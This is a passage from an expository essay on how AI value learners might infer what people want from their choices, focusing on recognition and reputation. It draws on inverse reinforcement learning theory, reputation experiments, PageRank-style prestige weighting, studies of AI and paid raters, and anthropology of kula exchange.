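Cao and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover the reward, up to a constant, by seeing the same person act under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Suppose Ana is in her last week on the project and no longer cares what happens to it. Her γ is now close to 0, so her log-odds measure the immediate reward. If they fall from 1 to 0, she was repairing crashes for what came later. But the designer can't tell from that week whether she wanted stable software or the thanks, because she won't be there for either. To find out, the designer needs a change that affects only one of them, such as a month without names in the release notes.

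Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments, but nobody can do that to a volunteer project. They also study the more realistic case in which the experimenter has a fixed set of environments, and find that choosing the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible plan.

### When the reward depends on other people

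So far we have treated the users as part of Ana's environment. But they make choices too, and what Ana gets out of an announcement depends on what they do. Mathematicians call this a game. Researchers who observe a game often assume that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards are consistent with an observed equilibrium. Their running example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. If a researcher sees both hunt stag in equilibrium, then each does at least as well hunting stag as switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. The observation doesn't constrain the rewards for any other combination of choices. Freihaut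 and Ramponi give one set of rewards under which hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters no longer need to trust each other. Another set creates new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. Both sets fit the observation but describe quite different social situations.

Some randomness in the hunters' choices helps, because the researcher then sees every action sometimes. In one version, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the game is symmetric and that they know how random each hunter is. From the two hunters' choice probabilities, they can then recover two differences between rewards, but not the four rewards themselves. Hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare if the other hunter hunts stag, and hunting hare is worth about 1 more than hunting stag if the other hunts hare.

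In general, a player's behavior reveals only the average reward of each action across the other players' responses. Suppose Ana values an announcement at 4 if users receive it warmly and −2 if they ignore it, compared with saying nothing. If each happens half the time, her average is 1. Another maintainer values announcing at 1 whatever the reception. Both announce 73% of their repairs, so no amount of data from this situation can distinguish them. If users begin to respond warmly nine times out of ten, Ana's average rises to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4 and she announces 97% of her repairs, while the other maintainer stays at 73%.

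Freihaut and Ramponi do find assumptions that make the reward identifiable up to a constant. The game must be zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the reward must be separable, a sum of one term for the player's own action and another for the opponent's. Neither assumption suits recognition. Ana's gain from being thanked isn't the users' loss, and separability implies that a warm response would be worth just as much to her if she had released nothing.

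Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, set a more practical goal. Their learner needs a reward that predicts other people's responses well enough to plan by, even if it isn't the true one. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. For example, a ranger service chooses how to patrol a park, and a poacher then decides where to go. They measure success by how much the leader loses when planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

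They prove that watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can fail even with unlimited data. There are games in which, whatever single policy the leader uses, no method can guarantee a loss below a certain level more than half the time. This isn't true of every game, but a designer who has watched only one policy has no general way to know whether it is true of theirs.

Varying the policy solves the problem. The leader first tries a fixed spread of policies to get a rough estimate of the follower's reward. Then, in every round, it uses the current estimate to pick the policy whose response should be most informative, observes what the follower does and updates the estimate. After K rounds, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds halve it. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games, apart from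 logarithmic factors. In simulated anti-poaching games, averaged over 50 runs, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including some that were given examples from players who had already solved the game.

In the software project, the leader is whoever sets the rules for credit. If the release notes have always listed authors in small print at the bottom, even a complete record of Ana's choices may not predict what she would do if her name appeared at the top or not at all. The leader would have to try different rules and see how she responds.

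The theorems cover much simpler situations than this, though. There are two players, who meet in separate rounds with no lasting consequences, and the learner knows in advance which features the follower might care about. The proof also requires an initial phase that can be extremely long. The follower's reward has to stay the same while the leader experiments, but a volunteer's reward may well change if their name keeps disappearing from the release notes.

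### Does Ana want recognition?

All this is easier to see in a single calculation. When Ana finishes a fix, she can release it publicly, with an announcement under her name, or quietly, by adding it to the next version without comment. Suppose her log-odds of going public are

d + k·r

Here r is the extra recognition she expects from going public, k is the weight she gives to recognition, and d is the difference in private worth, meaning how much she would prefer the public release if no recognition followed. d could be positive because she thinks an announcement would be useful to the users, or negative because she finds it a chore to write.

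For Ana's usual audience, r = 1, and she goes public 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. So d + k = 1, which isn't enough to determine both d and k. Ana might care only about informing people (d = 1, k = 0), care only about recognition (d = 0, k = 1), or hate writing announcements but want recognition badly (d = −1, k = 2). The table shows how often she would go public with other audiences in each case.

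| d, k | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| −1, 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

A learner could pick any row if it only had to imitate Ana in front of her usual audience, but it would need to know which row was true if it advised the project on whether to drop names from its release notes.

Suppose the designer finds a second audience from which Ana expects half as much recognition, and she goes public there exactly half the time. Her log-odds are 0, so d + 0.5k = 0. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.5k = 1, so k = 2 and d = −1, and only the last row fits both equations.

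This works only if d and k are the same for both audiences. Suppose the usual audience is the users' mailing list and the other is the group of maintainers, who will see the fix in the code anyway. An announcement tells the users something and tells the maintainers nothing. Then d could be 1 for the users and 0 for the maintainers, with k = 0 throughout, and this fits both observations perfectly. The learner would conclude that Ana craves recognition when she only wants to be useful. Or she may care more about the maintainers' opinion than the users', which changes k. (Whose recognition the learner should count is a question of its own.)

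A third audience would provide a check on whether d and k are fixed. If they are, r = 0.25 should give log-odds of −0.5, or a public release 38% of the time. But the check wouldn't reveal the error if announcements are more useful wherever they earn more recognition, which seems likely enough.

The designer also has to know r as Ana sees it. If she actually expects 0.8 from the second audience, not 0.5, the same choices imply k = 5 and d = −4. A modest mistake about her expectations has made her seem to care far more about recognition than she does. Her choices can't correct the mistake, because they depend on r only through the product k·r.

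### The choice comes before the response

Suppose the designer has solved all these problems and knows that d = −1, k = 2 and r = 1. Ana goes public on Friday. When she decides, the announcement is worth −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 more to her than silence. If users respond as she expected, it turns out to be worth that much. If nobody responds, it turns out to be worth −1 + 2 × 0 = −1, and she would have been better off saying nothing. The record of her choice is the same whether or not users respond.

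Ana's choice shows what recognition she expected, but not whether she received it. Attempted value is the worth people try to have recognized, and realized value is the worth an audience recognizes. On Turner and Graeber's account, a learner that observes only choices has evidence only of attempted value. It could know precisely how much Ana wants recognition and still not know whether she has ever received any.

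An individualist can fairly reply that Ana will learn from experience. If users keep ignoring her, she will expect less and announce less. With r at 0.2, her log-odds drop to −0.6 and she goes public only 35% of the time, so the lack of response eventually affects her choices. But the cause is hard to identify from those choices, because the same drop would appear if she had grown more tired of writing announcements, with d falling from −1 to −2.6. Her choices also follow her beliefs about recognition, which may be wrong. Users may be praising her on a forum she never visits, or the messages she receives may come from a program, as in the earlier case of false belief.

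Economists often assume that people's expectations are right on average. If Ana's are, then over many releases the recognition she expects equals the recognition she gets, and her choices are a reasonable guide to both. The assumption may hold for someone who has been on a project for ten years but not for a newcomer. Testing it requires a record of the responses she received, to compare with what she expected.

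### Where expected recognition comes from

In Ana's formula, r is a number given to the designer. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed an influential model of how people arrive at r. In their model, people care what onlookers will conclude about their motives. They like to appear generous or dedicated, and dislike appearing to be motivated by money.

Graf, Merz and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior*, write out a simple version in which a person decides whether to do a good deed. Doing it brings a direct benefit:

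intrinsic motivation + extrinsic motivation (if there is a reward) − cost

It also brings a reputational benefit:

visibility × (weight × perceived intrinsic motivation − weight × perceived extrinsic motivation)

Each weight measures how much the person cares about that side of their image. The perceived motivations are what an onlooker would infer from the deed and whether it was rewarded. People do the deed if the two benefits together are larger than what they would get by not doing it.

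Whether a bounty encourages or discourages someone can depend on who is watching. Suppose a company offers one for crash repairs. Ana's intrinsic motivation is 0.3, the bounty is worth 0.2 to her and the effort subtracts 0.45. If nobody is watching, her direct benefit is −0.15 without the bounty and 0.05 with it, so she does the repair only if there is a bounty. Now suppose everyone is watching and both weights are 1. Without a bounty, doing the repair raises people's opinion of her dedication by 0.4, so the total is 0.25 and she does it. With a bounty, it raises their opinion of her dedication by only 0.35 and also makes her look 0.45 more interested in money. The total is 0.05 + 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.05, so she doesn't do it.

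Experiments have found something similar. In one that Graf and colleagues describe, people worked harder for a charity when they were paid for it, if nobody else could see the payment. When others could see it, the paid people worked no harder than unpaid people, and sometimes less hard.

The model makes the Ana calculation less reliable, because r now depends on what the audience believes about bounties, volunteers and money. Bénabou and Tirole assumed that looking interested in a reward always counts against a person. Graf and colleagues let it count for or against, depending on local norms, and tested the idea on blood donation with a survey of 26,192 people in 28 European countries. About 38% had given blood at some time. Where donors could get time off work, people were more likely to have donated if their country approved of that reward. For money, Graf and colleagues found no significant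 interaction of this kind, although donation was somewhat more common where people approved of paying donors. The evidence is mixed, and the countries differ in many other ways. Still, the results give a designer some reason to expect that a weight on recognition learned in one community will be wrong in another.

Another limitation of the model is that its onlookers reason correctly from what they see, so it can't easily represent users who thank Ben for a repair that Ana made.

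### What the experiments measured

#### Cleaning a river in public

The clearest recent evidence that people behave differently when others can see who is contributing comes from a computer game. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. Players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard, but the apples grow only if a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean. Pollution keeps building up, and a player can't collect apples while cleaning the river, so each player does better if someone else cleans it.

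Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes. In the seven identifiable rounds, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each person had recently cleaned. In the seven anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. Half the groups began with the identifiable rounds and half with the anonymous ones. Each point was worth half a penny, and people received about £31 on average.

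Groups cleaned more, earned more, and took turns at the river more often when players could tell one another apart. The groups that took turns most also tended to earn most. The F ratios, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation left over, were 199.4 for cleaning and 89.4 for earnings, so chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. A high F ratio does not by itself mean that an effect is large.

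Hughes and colleagues then trained artificial agents to play the game, adding a term for reputation to the reward from apples. If c is the agent's own recent cleaning and m the group's average, the term is

−α·max(m − c, 0) − β·max(c − m, 0)

with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. An agent that falls 2 units below the average loses 5.4, and one that rises 2 units above it loses 0.36. The agents reproduced the human pattern, including the turn-taking.

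The formula uses only the amounts of cleaning, not anyone's opinion of anyone, so this does not measure how much people want recognition. The term is also never positive, so the agents avoid looking lazy but gain nothing from being admired.

The human result has other possible explanations too. Colors and bars let players see whose turn it was, which makes cooperation easier even for people who don't care what others think. Players could also fine one another, which is easier when they can recognize the person they want to fine. In terms of the Ana calculation, the experiment changed r and probably d as well. Hughes and colleagues say their model is the first of its kind to reproduce the effect of anonymity, but they don't claim that reputation necessarily drives the human players.

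#### The price of pride and shame

A person who works harder in public may be enjoying the attention or dreading it. To distinguish the two, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, observed how people behaved when their results were made public and also measured how much money that publicity was worth to people at different levels of performance.

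They did this in experiments on exercise and on work for charity. The exercise experiment took place at a YMCA in North Carolina, and an earlier version of the paper reported that public recognition raised attendance there by 17–23% over a month. The charity experiment used students in a classroom, volunteers in a laboratory and people online. Recognition encouraged the desired behavior in all the experiments, but while people who performed well gained from the publicity, people who performed badly lost a good deal. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of the charity experiment and reproduced its results.

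Suppose Ana's project published a monthly ranking of maintainers. The person at the top might value this at $6, and the two at the bottom might each pay $5 to get rid of it. All three would work harder, one out of pride and two to escape embarrassment. A learner that saw only the extra work would infer that the ranking was a success, even though it left the three worse off by $4 in total. The learner would need to know how recognition felt to each person, which it couldn't tell from the extra work.

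#### Wanting what everyone would rather do without

The gap can be even wider when each person's choice depends on everyone else's. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram among college students, with real money at stake. The usual way to value such a product is to ask how much a user would need to be paid to give it up. This assumes that everyone else will keep using it, and a person who leaves while their friends stay can be socially excluded.

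In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues therefore measured how much money students would accept to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs, and what it would be worth to them if the other students deactivated too. Users required an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok alone and $47 to deactivate Instagram alone. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, to have everyone deactivate, themselves included.

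If a world in which everyone uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average student, quitting while everyone else stays is worth −$59, and a world in which nobody uses it is worth +$28. Each student's best choice is to stay, even though the average student would prefer that the platform disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and they found that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

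A value learner trained on individual usage would see students opening TikTok every day and refusing substantial payments to stop. It would conclude that they value the platform highly, and an assistant built on it would help them use it more. A learner could draw the same conclusion about demonstration videos in Ben's area of software. If every project posts a video because a project without one looks abandoned, each maintainer's choice to make one shows only that no maintainer wants to have the only project without a video.

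The study shows that choices made while everyone else's behavior stays fixed can be a bad guide to what people want for the group. It doesn't prove that value depends on social recognition. The preference for a world without TikTok is still an individual one, and students might dislike leaving alone for practical reasons unrelated to their standing, such as missing invitations.

### How far better experiments help

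An economist could point out that this evidence supports choice data. Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the trap by offering people a different choice, one that included what everyone else would do. Butera and colleagues measured pride and shame by putting a price on them. If ordinary choices hide the value of recognition, experimenters can design choices that reveal it. For Ana, an experimenter could separately vary who hears about a fix, whose name is on it and whether it gets made, and ask what she would give up for each combination.

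This reply is largely right about identifiability. The three Anas in the table look alike only because the designer watched them in front of one audience. The theorems on IRL and games lead to the same advice, which is to vary the conditions and choose the variations that best separate the remaining explanations. A designer who can run such experiments has no reason to call Ana's wish for recognition unknowable.

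The remedy works less well when people notice the act of choosing. If the project let Ana pay to have her name in the announcement, and others could see that she had paid, she would look vain, which would change the value of having her name there. Even in private, she might feel embarrassed at having asked. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that revealed preference faces fundamental difficulties when the act of choosing affects people's welfare through guilt, pride or anxiety. They propose redefining the options to account for this, which would make "Ana's name appears" and "Ana's name appears because she asked" different options. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the experimenter's work harder, because if Ana chooses the first option, she gets the second.

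An experimenter also has to know what to vary. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about other students at the same time because they already suspected that other students mattered. An experimenter who had never heard of the maintainers' private chat, where most of the project's reputations are made, would leave it out of every option, and Ana's answers, though honest and precise, would be about the wrong audience.

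Even an ideal experiment could not show whether Ana has the recognition she values. It could establish that she would give up six hours of free time for the users to know who had fixed the crash. But as long as her beliefs about the users were the same, she would give the same answer whether they already knew, had never noticed the crash, or were thanking Ben. The experimenter could tell her the truth and ask again, but would first have to find it out from the users.

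## Establish whose recognition counts

A designer who asks the users how much recognition Ana has received assumes that they are the right people to ask. But Ana may hardly notice their thanks and may work instead for the respect of the other maintainers, or of a dozen specialists on other projects who would understand why the repair was hard. The learner needs to identify whose recognition counts before it records any.

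### Society as the actor sees it

Graeber defines society from the point of view of someone trying to be good at something. That person takes some people's assessments seriously, while there are others "whose views it never even occurs to one to think about". For most people pursuing a particular kind of value, he argues, the first group is society. This group exists mainly in their imagination and becomes visible only on occasions such as funerals, graduations and games.

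By this definition, Ana and Ben can work on the same project but live in different societies. Hers may consist of maintainers who read code, and his of people who watch demonstration videos. Each is an arena, a setting with its own audience and its own standard of worth. Graeber thinks complex societies contain many arenas, that each seems like a whole universe from the inside, and that people move between them without much unease. He sees politics as largely a struggle over how the arenas relate.

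According to Graeber, Max Weber saw two contests going on at once. Members of a status group, such as doctors or monks, compete for the group's own kind of esteem, while the group as a whole tries to establish that esteem as the highest in society. In an example Graeber borrows from Daniel Wolk, German students in the dueling societies of Weber's day fought over insults much as twentieth-century street gangs in Chicago and Los Angeles did. But the students were often aristocrats preparing for high government posts, and their honor ranked near the top of German society, whereas most Americans despise the gangs' version. An observer inside either group would record an insult, a challenge, a fight and respect for the winner, but that record wouldn't show how the rest of the country regarded the contest.

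Pierre Bourdieu called arenas such as art and academia "fields". Players in each field compete for its particular form of "capital", while the economic and political fields threaten to absorb the others. Bourdieu read the slogan "art for art's sake" as part of art's defense against this. Graeber finds Weber's idea more useful for subcultures and Bourdieu's for academia, sport and the art world. For a designer, Bourdieu's idea is a practical warning that outsiders may be changing an arena's standard. If a company that funds Ana's project starts rewarding downloads, the maintainers may start praising whatever raises downloads, and a learner that watched only the maintainers would mistake this praise for their opinion of good code.

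### How to find an audience

The obvious method is to ask Ana whose opinion of her work matters to her. She can name people whom a record of her behavior would reveal less easily, such as a teacher who has died or people she has never met. But she may name the people she thinks she ought to care about, and she can't name anyone whose views she has never thought about. The people she names may also not know she exists.

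A designer could instead observe whose attention changes what Ana does. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) uses this idea to test language-model agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. It tells an agent either that future opponents will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous, then subtracts the anonymous cooperation rate from the public one. Suppose Ana writes full explanations for 80% of her repairs when the maintainers will read them, 55% when only users will, and 50% when nobody will. The maintainers' attention then adds 30 percentage points and the users' adds 5.

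This seems to show that the maintainers are her audience, but a maintainer who could revoke her access might affect her the same way even if she didn't respect his opinion. In the game, a good public record may also persuade later opponents to cooperate, so an agent could behave better in public out of self-interest. The method can also miss an audience. If Ana has fully absorbed the maintainers' standard, she may write the explanation every time, and the difference will be zero.

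The designer can also trace deference by recording whose judgment people adopt in place of their own. For example, two maintainers who disagree about a patch may ask a colleague to decide and then accept the decision. Such records don't depend on anyone's self-knowledge, and many projects already keep them. But they don't distinguish respect from fear or convenience, and the designer needs a starting list of people to observe. If that list includes only people with accounts on the code repository, users without accounts can't appear in the results, however much the maintainers care about them.

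These methods fail for different reasons, so the designer can be more confident when they agree. If Ana names the maintainers, makes more effort for them and accepts their judgments, they are very probably her audience. If she names the users but never does anything differently for them, the designer should find out why before deciding whose recognition counts.

### Giving more weight to recognized people

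Even within one audience, some people's recognition usually counts for more than others'. A value learner could calculate how much more from records of who defers to whom. It would give more weight to recognition from people who are themselves recognized, and would weight the recognition they receive in the same way.

According to *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009), Edmund Landau proposed a version of this idea in 1895 for scoring chess tournaments, and John Seeley applied it in 1949 to data on who likes whom, since it matters more to be liked by someone who is well liked. The idea became famous through PageRank, the method behind Google's early search engine, which treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it.

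Suppose three maintainers, A, B and C, assess the project's work. A defers half to B and half to C, B defers wholly to C, and C defers half to A and half to B. Each person's weight is the sum of the deference they receive, multiplied by the weight of whoever gives it:

w(A) = ½·w(C)

w(B) = ½·w(A) + ½·w(C)

w(C) = ½·w(A) + w(B)

If we first set w(C) to 1, then w(A) is 0.5 and w(B) is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and these values also satisfy the last equation. The weights total 2.25, so dividing each by 2.25 makes them add up to 1.

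| Assessor | Counting heads | Share of all deference received | Recursive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A receives only a sixth of the deference but ends up with more than a fifth of the weight, because it comes from C.

The choice of weights can change which item ranks higher. Suppose A, B and C give Ana's repair 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, and Ben's video 9, 6 and 4. The video scores higher with equal weights, by 6.3 to 5.3, but the repair scores higher with recursive weights, by 6.1 to 5.8.

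Whether this is an improvement depends on why people defer to C. If C knows the code best, counting everyone equally discards useful knowledge. But people may defer to C only because they are reluctant to argue with the project's founder. The equations treat both kinds of deference alike. Vigna also notes that Landau himself later published an example in which small changes to the table of results made the equations produce paradoxical rankings.

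### When two arenas ignore each other

Now suppose there are also two presenters, D and E, who make videos and defer only to each other, and the maintainers never defer to them. A, B and C still share their group's total weight in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and D and E split theirs equally. But the equations don't determine how much weight each group gets, because they hold whether the maintainers have 90% of the total, 50%, or none.

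The identifiability problem arises again here, this time preventing the learner from ranking whole arenas. If nobody in one group defers to anyone in the other, the split between the groups remains undetermined no matter how many more decisions the designer observes.

A little deference between the two groups can make things worse. If C transfers just 1% of their deference to D, and nothing comes back, the only solution gives D and E all the weight and the maintainers none. If D gives 1% to C instead, the maintainers get all the weight. This happens because a group that passes weight out and gets none back eventually loses all of it, however small the share it passes.

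The web has the same difficulty, since large parts of it don't link to one another. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010) explains the remedy by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random. At each step, the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's importance is the share of time the surfer spends there. The jumps guarantee a single set of importance scores because they give every page a minimum importance that doesn't depend on its links.

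Applied to the project, this remedy gives the maintainers 60% of the weight and the presenters 40%, which are their shares of the five people. No deference passes between the groups, so each group's total depends entirely on where the jumps land, and they land on everyone equally. The method was meant to improve on counting heads, but it still divides the weight between the arenas by headcount. If the designer sent half the jumps to each group, the split would be 50–50. The sociologist Charles Hubbell, who added such an outside contribution to the equations in 1965, called it a boundary condition, and here the designer has to supply it.

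Real arenas often do defer to each other. If every maintainer gave 10% of their deference to the presenters and every presenter gave 20% to the maintainers, the flows would balance when the maintainers held two-thirds of the weight. But a maintainer who accepts Ben's advice on how to word an announcement isn't admitting that announcements matter more than code. To rank the arenas this way, the designer must assume that deference means the same thing in both directions.

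An individualist would look instead at how people who belong to both arenas divide their time. This is better evidence than deference of how Ana weighs maintenance against presentation, but the designer would still have to decide how much her weighting counts against Ben's. Graeber doubts that any formula exists for such comparisons. He observes that people do decide how far to neglect their families for their art, but resist attempts to turn the decision into a calculation. A designer can respect this by keeping a separate score for each arena, combining the scores only when a decision requires it, and stating the weights openly as a choice.

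### Merit and access in the art world

The largest study of recursive prestige comes from art, where quality is hard to measure independently. *Quantifying reputation and success in art* (Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016, covering 16,002 galleries and 7,568 museums in 143 countries. The study linked two institutions whenever an artist exhibited at one and then at the other, and calculated each institution's prestige from its links to other prestigious institutions. The calculation used no prices, yet the resulting ranks correlated at 0.88 with ranks based on sale prices of the exhibited artists' work.

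They then sorted artists by the average prestige of the places that held their first five exhibitions. "High" starters had an average in the top 20% of institutions, and "low" starters had one in the bottom 40%. Ten years after the fifth exhibition, 39% of high starters were still exhibiting, compared with 14% of low starters. Among artists with records long enough to compare the start and end of their careers, 58.6% of high starters finished in the top group and 0.2% in the bottom one, while 10.2% of low starters, or 240 people, reached the top. The highest gallery prices averaged $193,064 for high starters and $40,476 for low starters.

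These figures could arise because good galleries spot talent early, or because an early show at a good gallery helps the careers of artists who are no better than the rest. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) raised this objection when the study appeared, and added that records of hundreds of thousands more careers wouldn't settle the question, because knowing that an artist succeeded early doesn't explain why.

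Fraiberger and colleagues expect talent to be unrelated to the country where an artist was born, but artists from some countries were much more likely than others to start at prestigious institutions. This is decent evidence that access is unequal between countries. It is weaker evidence about talent, since a country can also affect an artist's training and free time, and therefore the quality of their work by their first exhibition. It also doesn't show whether galleries choose well among artists from the same country.

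Fraiberger and colleagues suggest blind selection and lotteries for places at prestigious venues to help neglected artists. A lottery would also provide the experiment missing from their data. If the winners went on to have more successful careers than the losers, access would have to be the cause, because only chance had determined who received it. But the same institutions would still be judging who had succeeded.

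A value learner that used recursive weights in an arena like this would reproduce the effects of early luck. If it also advised on whom to exhibit, hire or promote, it would strengthen those effects, because each recommendation would give more weight to people who already had it.

### Paid raters and AI raters

With language models, much of the recognition a learner sees comes from people paid to compare answers. Suppose a rater compares two AI explanations of a crash in Ana's software. The maintainers are the audience that could recognize the better explanation, but the rater probably isn't a maintainer. The rater follows a company's guidelines, and the rater's own audience is whoever checks the ratings and decides whether to keep paying. A careful rater therefore has some reason to choose the answer the checker would accept. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024)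 argues that it is hard to tell which values such a rating represents, even when the whole dataset is open to inspection.

Some raters are now AI systems, and many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed used language models as stand-ins for people. An AI rater could be good at predicting how an audience would respond without being able to take the audience's place.

#### Does recognition from an AI system count?

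Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested something close to this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Participants received a reply written by either an AI system or an untrained person. Separately, the researchers varied whether they said the reply came from AI or a human. AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size and roughly canceled out, Wakslak explained in a 2024 release from the researchers' university, USC. The AI label had a smaller negative effect on people with a more positive attitude to AI.

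Later work supports this. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a message felt less supported, even when it carried a human's name. Another paper's title states its finding: *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

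So how much people valued these messages depended partly on who they thought had sent them. An individualist can accept this by adding "a human wrote it" to the list of things people want. Feeling heard by a stranger is also very different from having standing among one's peers, and the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. But a designer can't fix the problem by removing the label. People would then be satisfied only because they were mistaken about who was responding, as Ana was when a program was sending her warm messages.

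#### Can a simulated audience predict a real one?

Prediction is easier to test, and much of the data comes from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked language models to play a panel of ten readers with different demographic profiles, and compared the panel with a single "generic reader" that gave the same number of scores. In 188 tests with a clear winner, one of Google's smaller models picked the best headline 39% of the time as the panel and 55% as the generic reader. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did so 42% and 62% of the time. Simulating a varied audience made the predictions worse, although the panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts.

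Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested whether training a model on readers' clicks helps it predict which of two headlines for the same article will get more clicks. Guessing would be right half the time. A small open model was right on 53.7% of 2,892 pairs when asked which headline it would click, and on 86.5% after training on earlier clicks. Anthropic's much larger Opus 5.5, which the researchers asked but did not train, reached 72.1%, not far above the 69.4% of a simple program that looked at which words the headlines contained. Before training, the small model also favored headlines phrased as questions, although question phrasing reduced clicks.

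The trained model did well because it learned from the recorded clicks of the real audience. Its test headlines came from the same site, in the months after the training data ended, so the result shows little about how it would do with other readers. Clicks are also not the same as recognition, since, as Jung and An point out, people may dislike clickbait and click on it anyway.

Simulating particular individuals has worked less well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only 0.20. On a measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, personas built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers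 scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as the average answer of ten randomly chosen people, so a designer who can reach ten members of the audience might do better to ask them.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports the same fault in other research on simulated respondents, along with biases whose direction changes unpredictably between topics. A designer therefore can't measure the bias on one topic and subtract it on another. Too little variation is a particular problem for a simulated audience because people who differ from everyone else are the first to disappear from it.

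### People the arena ignores

Suppose F is a blind user who relies on a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. F follows A's and C's judgments, but none of the maintainers follows F's. In the recursive equations for these four people, F's weight is zero. PageRank's random jumps would raise it to 0.15 / 4, or just under 4%. If Ana spends a week making the software work with screen readers, F's gratitude will hardly affect her score.

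The other ways of finding an audience also miss F. Ana doesn't name F when asked, and she doesn't work differently when F is watching. The learner may be correctly describing an arena in which F is ignored, rather than making a measurement error.

The arena's members could decide whether to admit F. They know its standard best, but they also gain from the present arrangement, and the art world gives little reason to think that insiders reliably correct it. Alternatively, the designer could choose a panel of experts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that choosing experts in advance prevents anyone from recognizing new expertise, and proposes collecting deference between values instead of between people.

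In its method, an AI interviewer asks each participant what they paid attention to in making a choice that mattered to them, then summarizes the answer as a value. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in a given situation, meaning that someone who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. These judgments form a graph of values. F could contribute a value about what makes software usable, and others could find it wiser than their own without having heard of F, which is an advantage over weighting people. But if nobody compares F's value with the maintainers', the graph splits into disconnected parts, and the ranking between them is again undetermined.

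Somebody also has to invite F. The proposal aims for "input legitimacy", which a process has if its participants believe that it consulted an appropriate group and counted their input appropriately. This test is sensible, but only participants apply it, so a process could pass with every participant's approval and still leave out F. The designer therefore needs a list of the people the software affects, drawn from a source other than the project's own records of deference.

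The learner can record that the software doesn't work with F's screen reader without asking the maintainers to recognize F, because this fact doesn't depend on their recognition. The maintainers might fairly object that an outsider shouldn't add members to their audience. They would be right about the title of lead maintainer, since that title is theirs to give.

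## Record who gave what to whom, and in what order

Even when the designer knows whose recognition counts, a single act of recognition can be hard to interpret. Suppose Ben gives Ana a spare phone for testing. The gift may start a friendship, return a favor from last month, or show the other maintainers that she can't afford a phone. Someone who sees only the gift can't tell which. To find out, the learner needs a relational history, an ordered record of who did or gave what to whom and how each party responded.

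### Shells that carry names

In kula exchange, men from islands off southeastern New Guinea sail to one another's villages and trade shell armbands for shell necklaces. The armbands travel around the islands in one direction and the necklaces in the other. People rarely wear them, and they compete to hold the most famous ones for a while before passing them on.

Munn (1986), in *The Fame of Gawa*, studied how people on one of these islands create value. In Graeber's retelling, the process begins with food. Gawans say that someone who eats too much lies down and sleeps, so nothing further comes of the meal. Someone who feeds a visitor from overseas gains an ally who is obligated to him. He can later call on such allies to obtain longer-lasting things, such as canoes and shells, which let him deal with people farther away. The greatest achievement is to pass on a shell so famous that it has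 its own name and history, because his name then travels with it. People he has never met come to regard him as important, which is what Munn means by fame.

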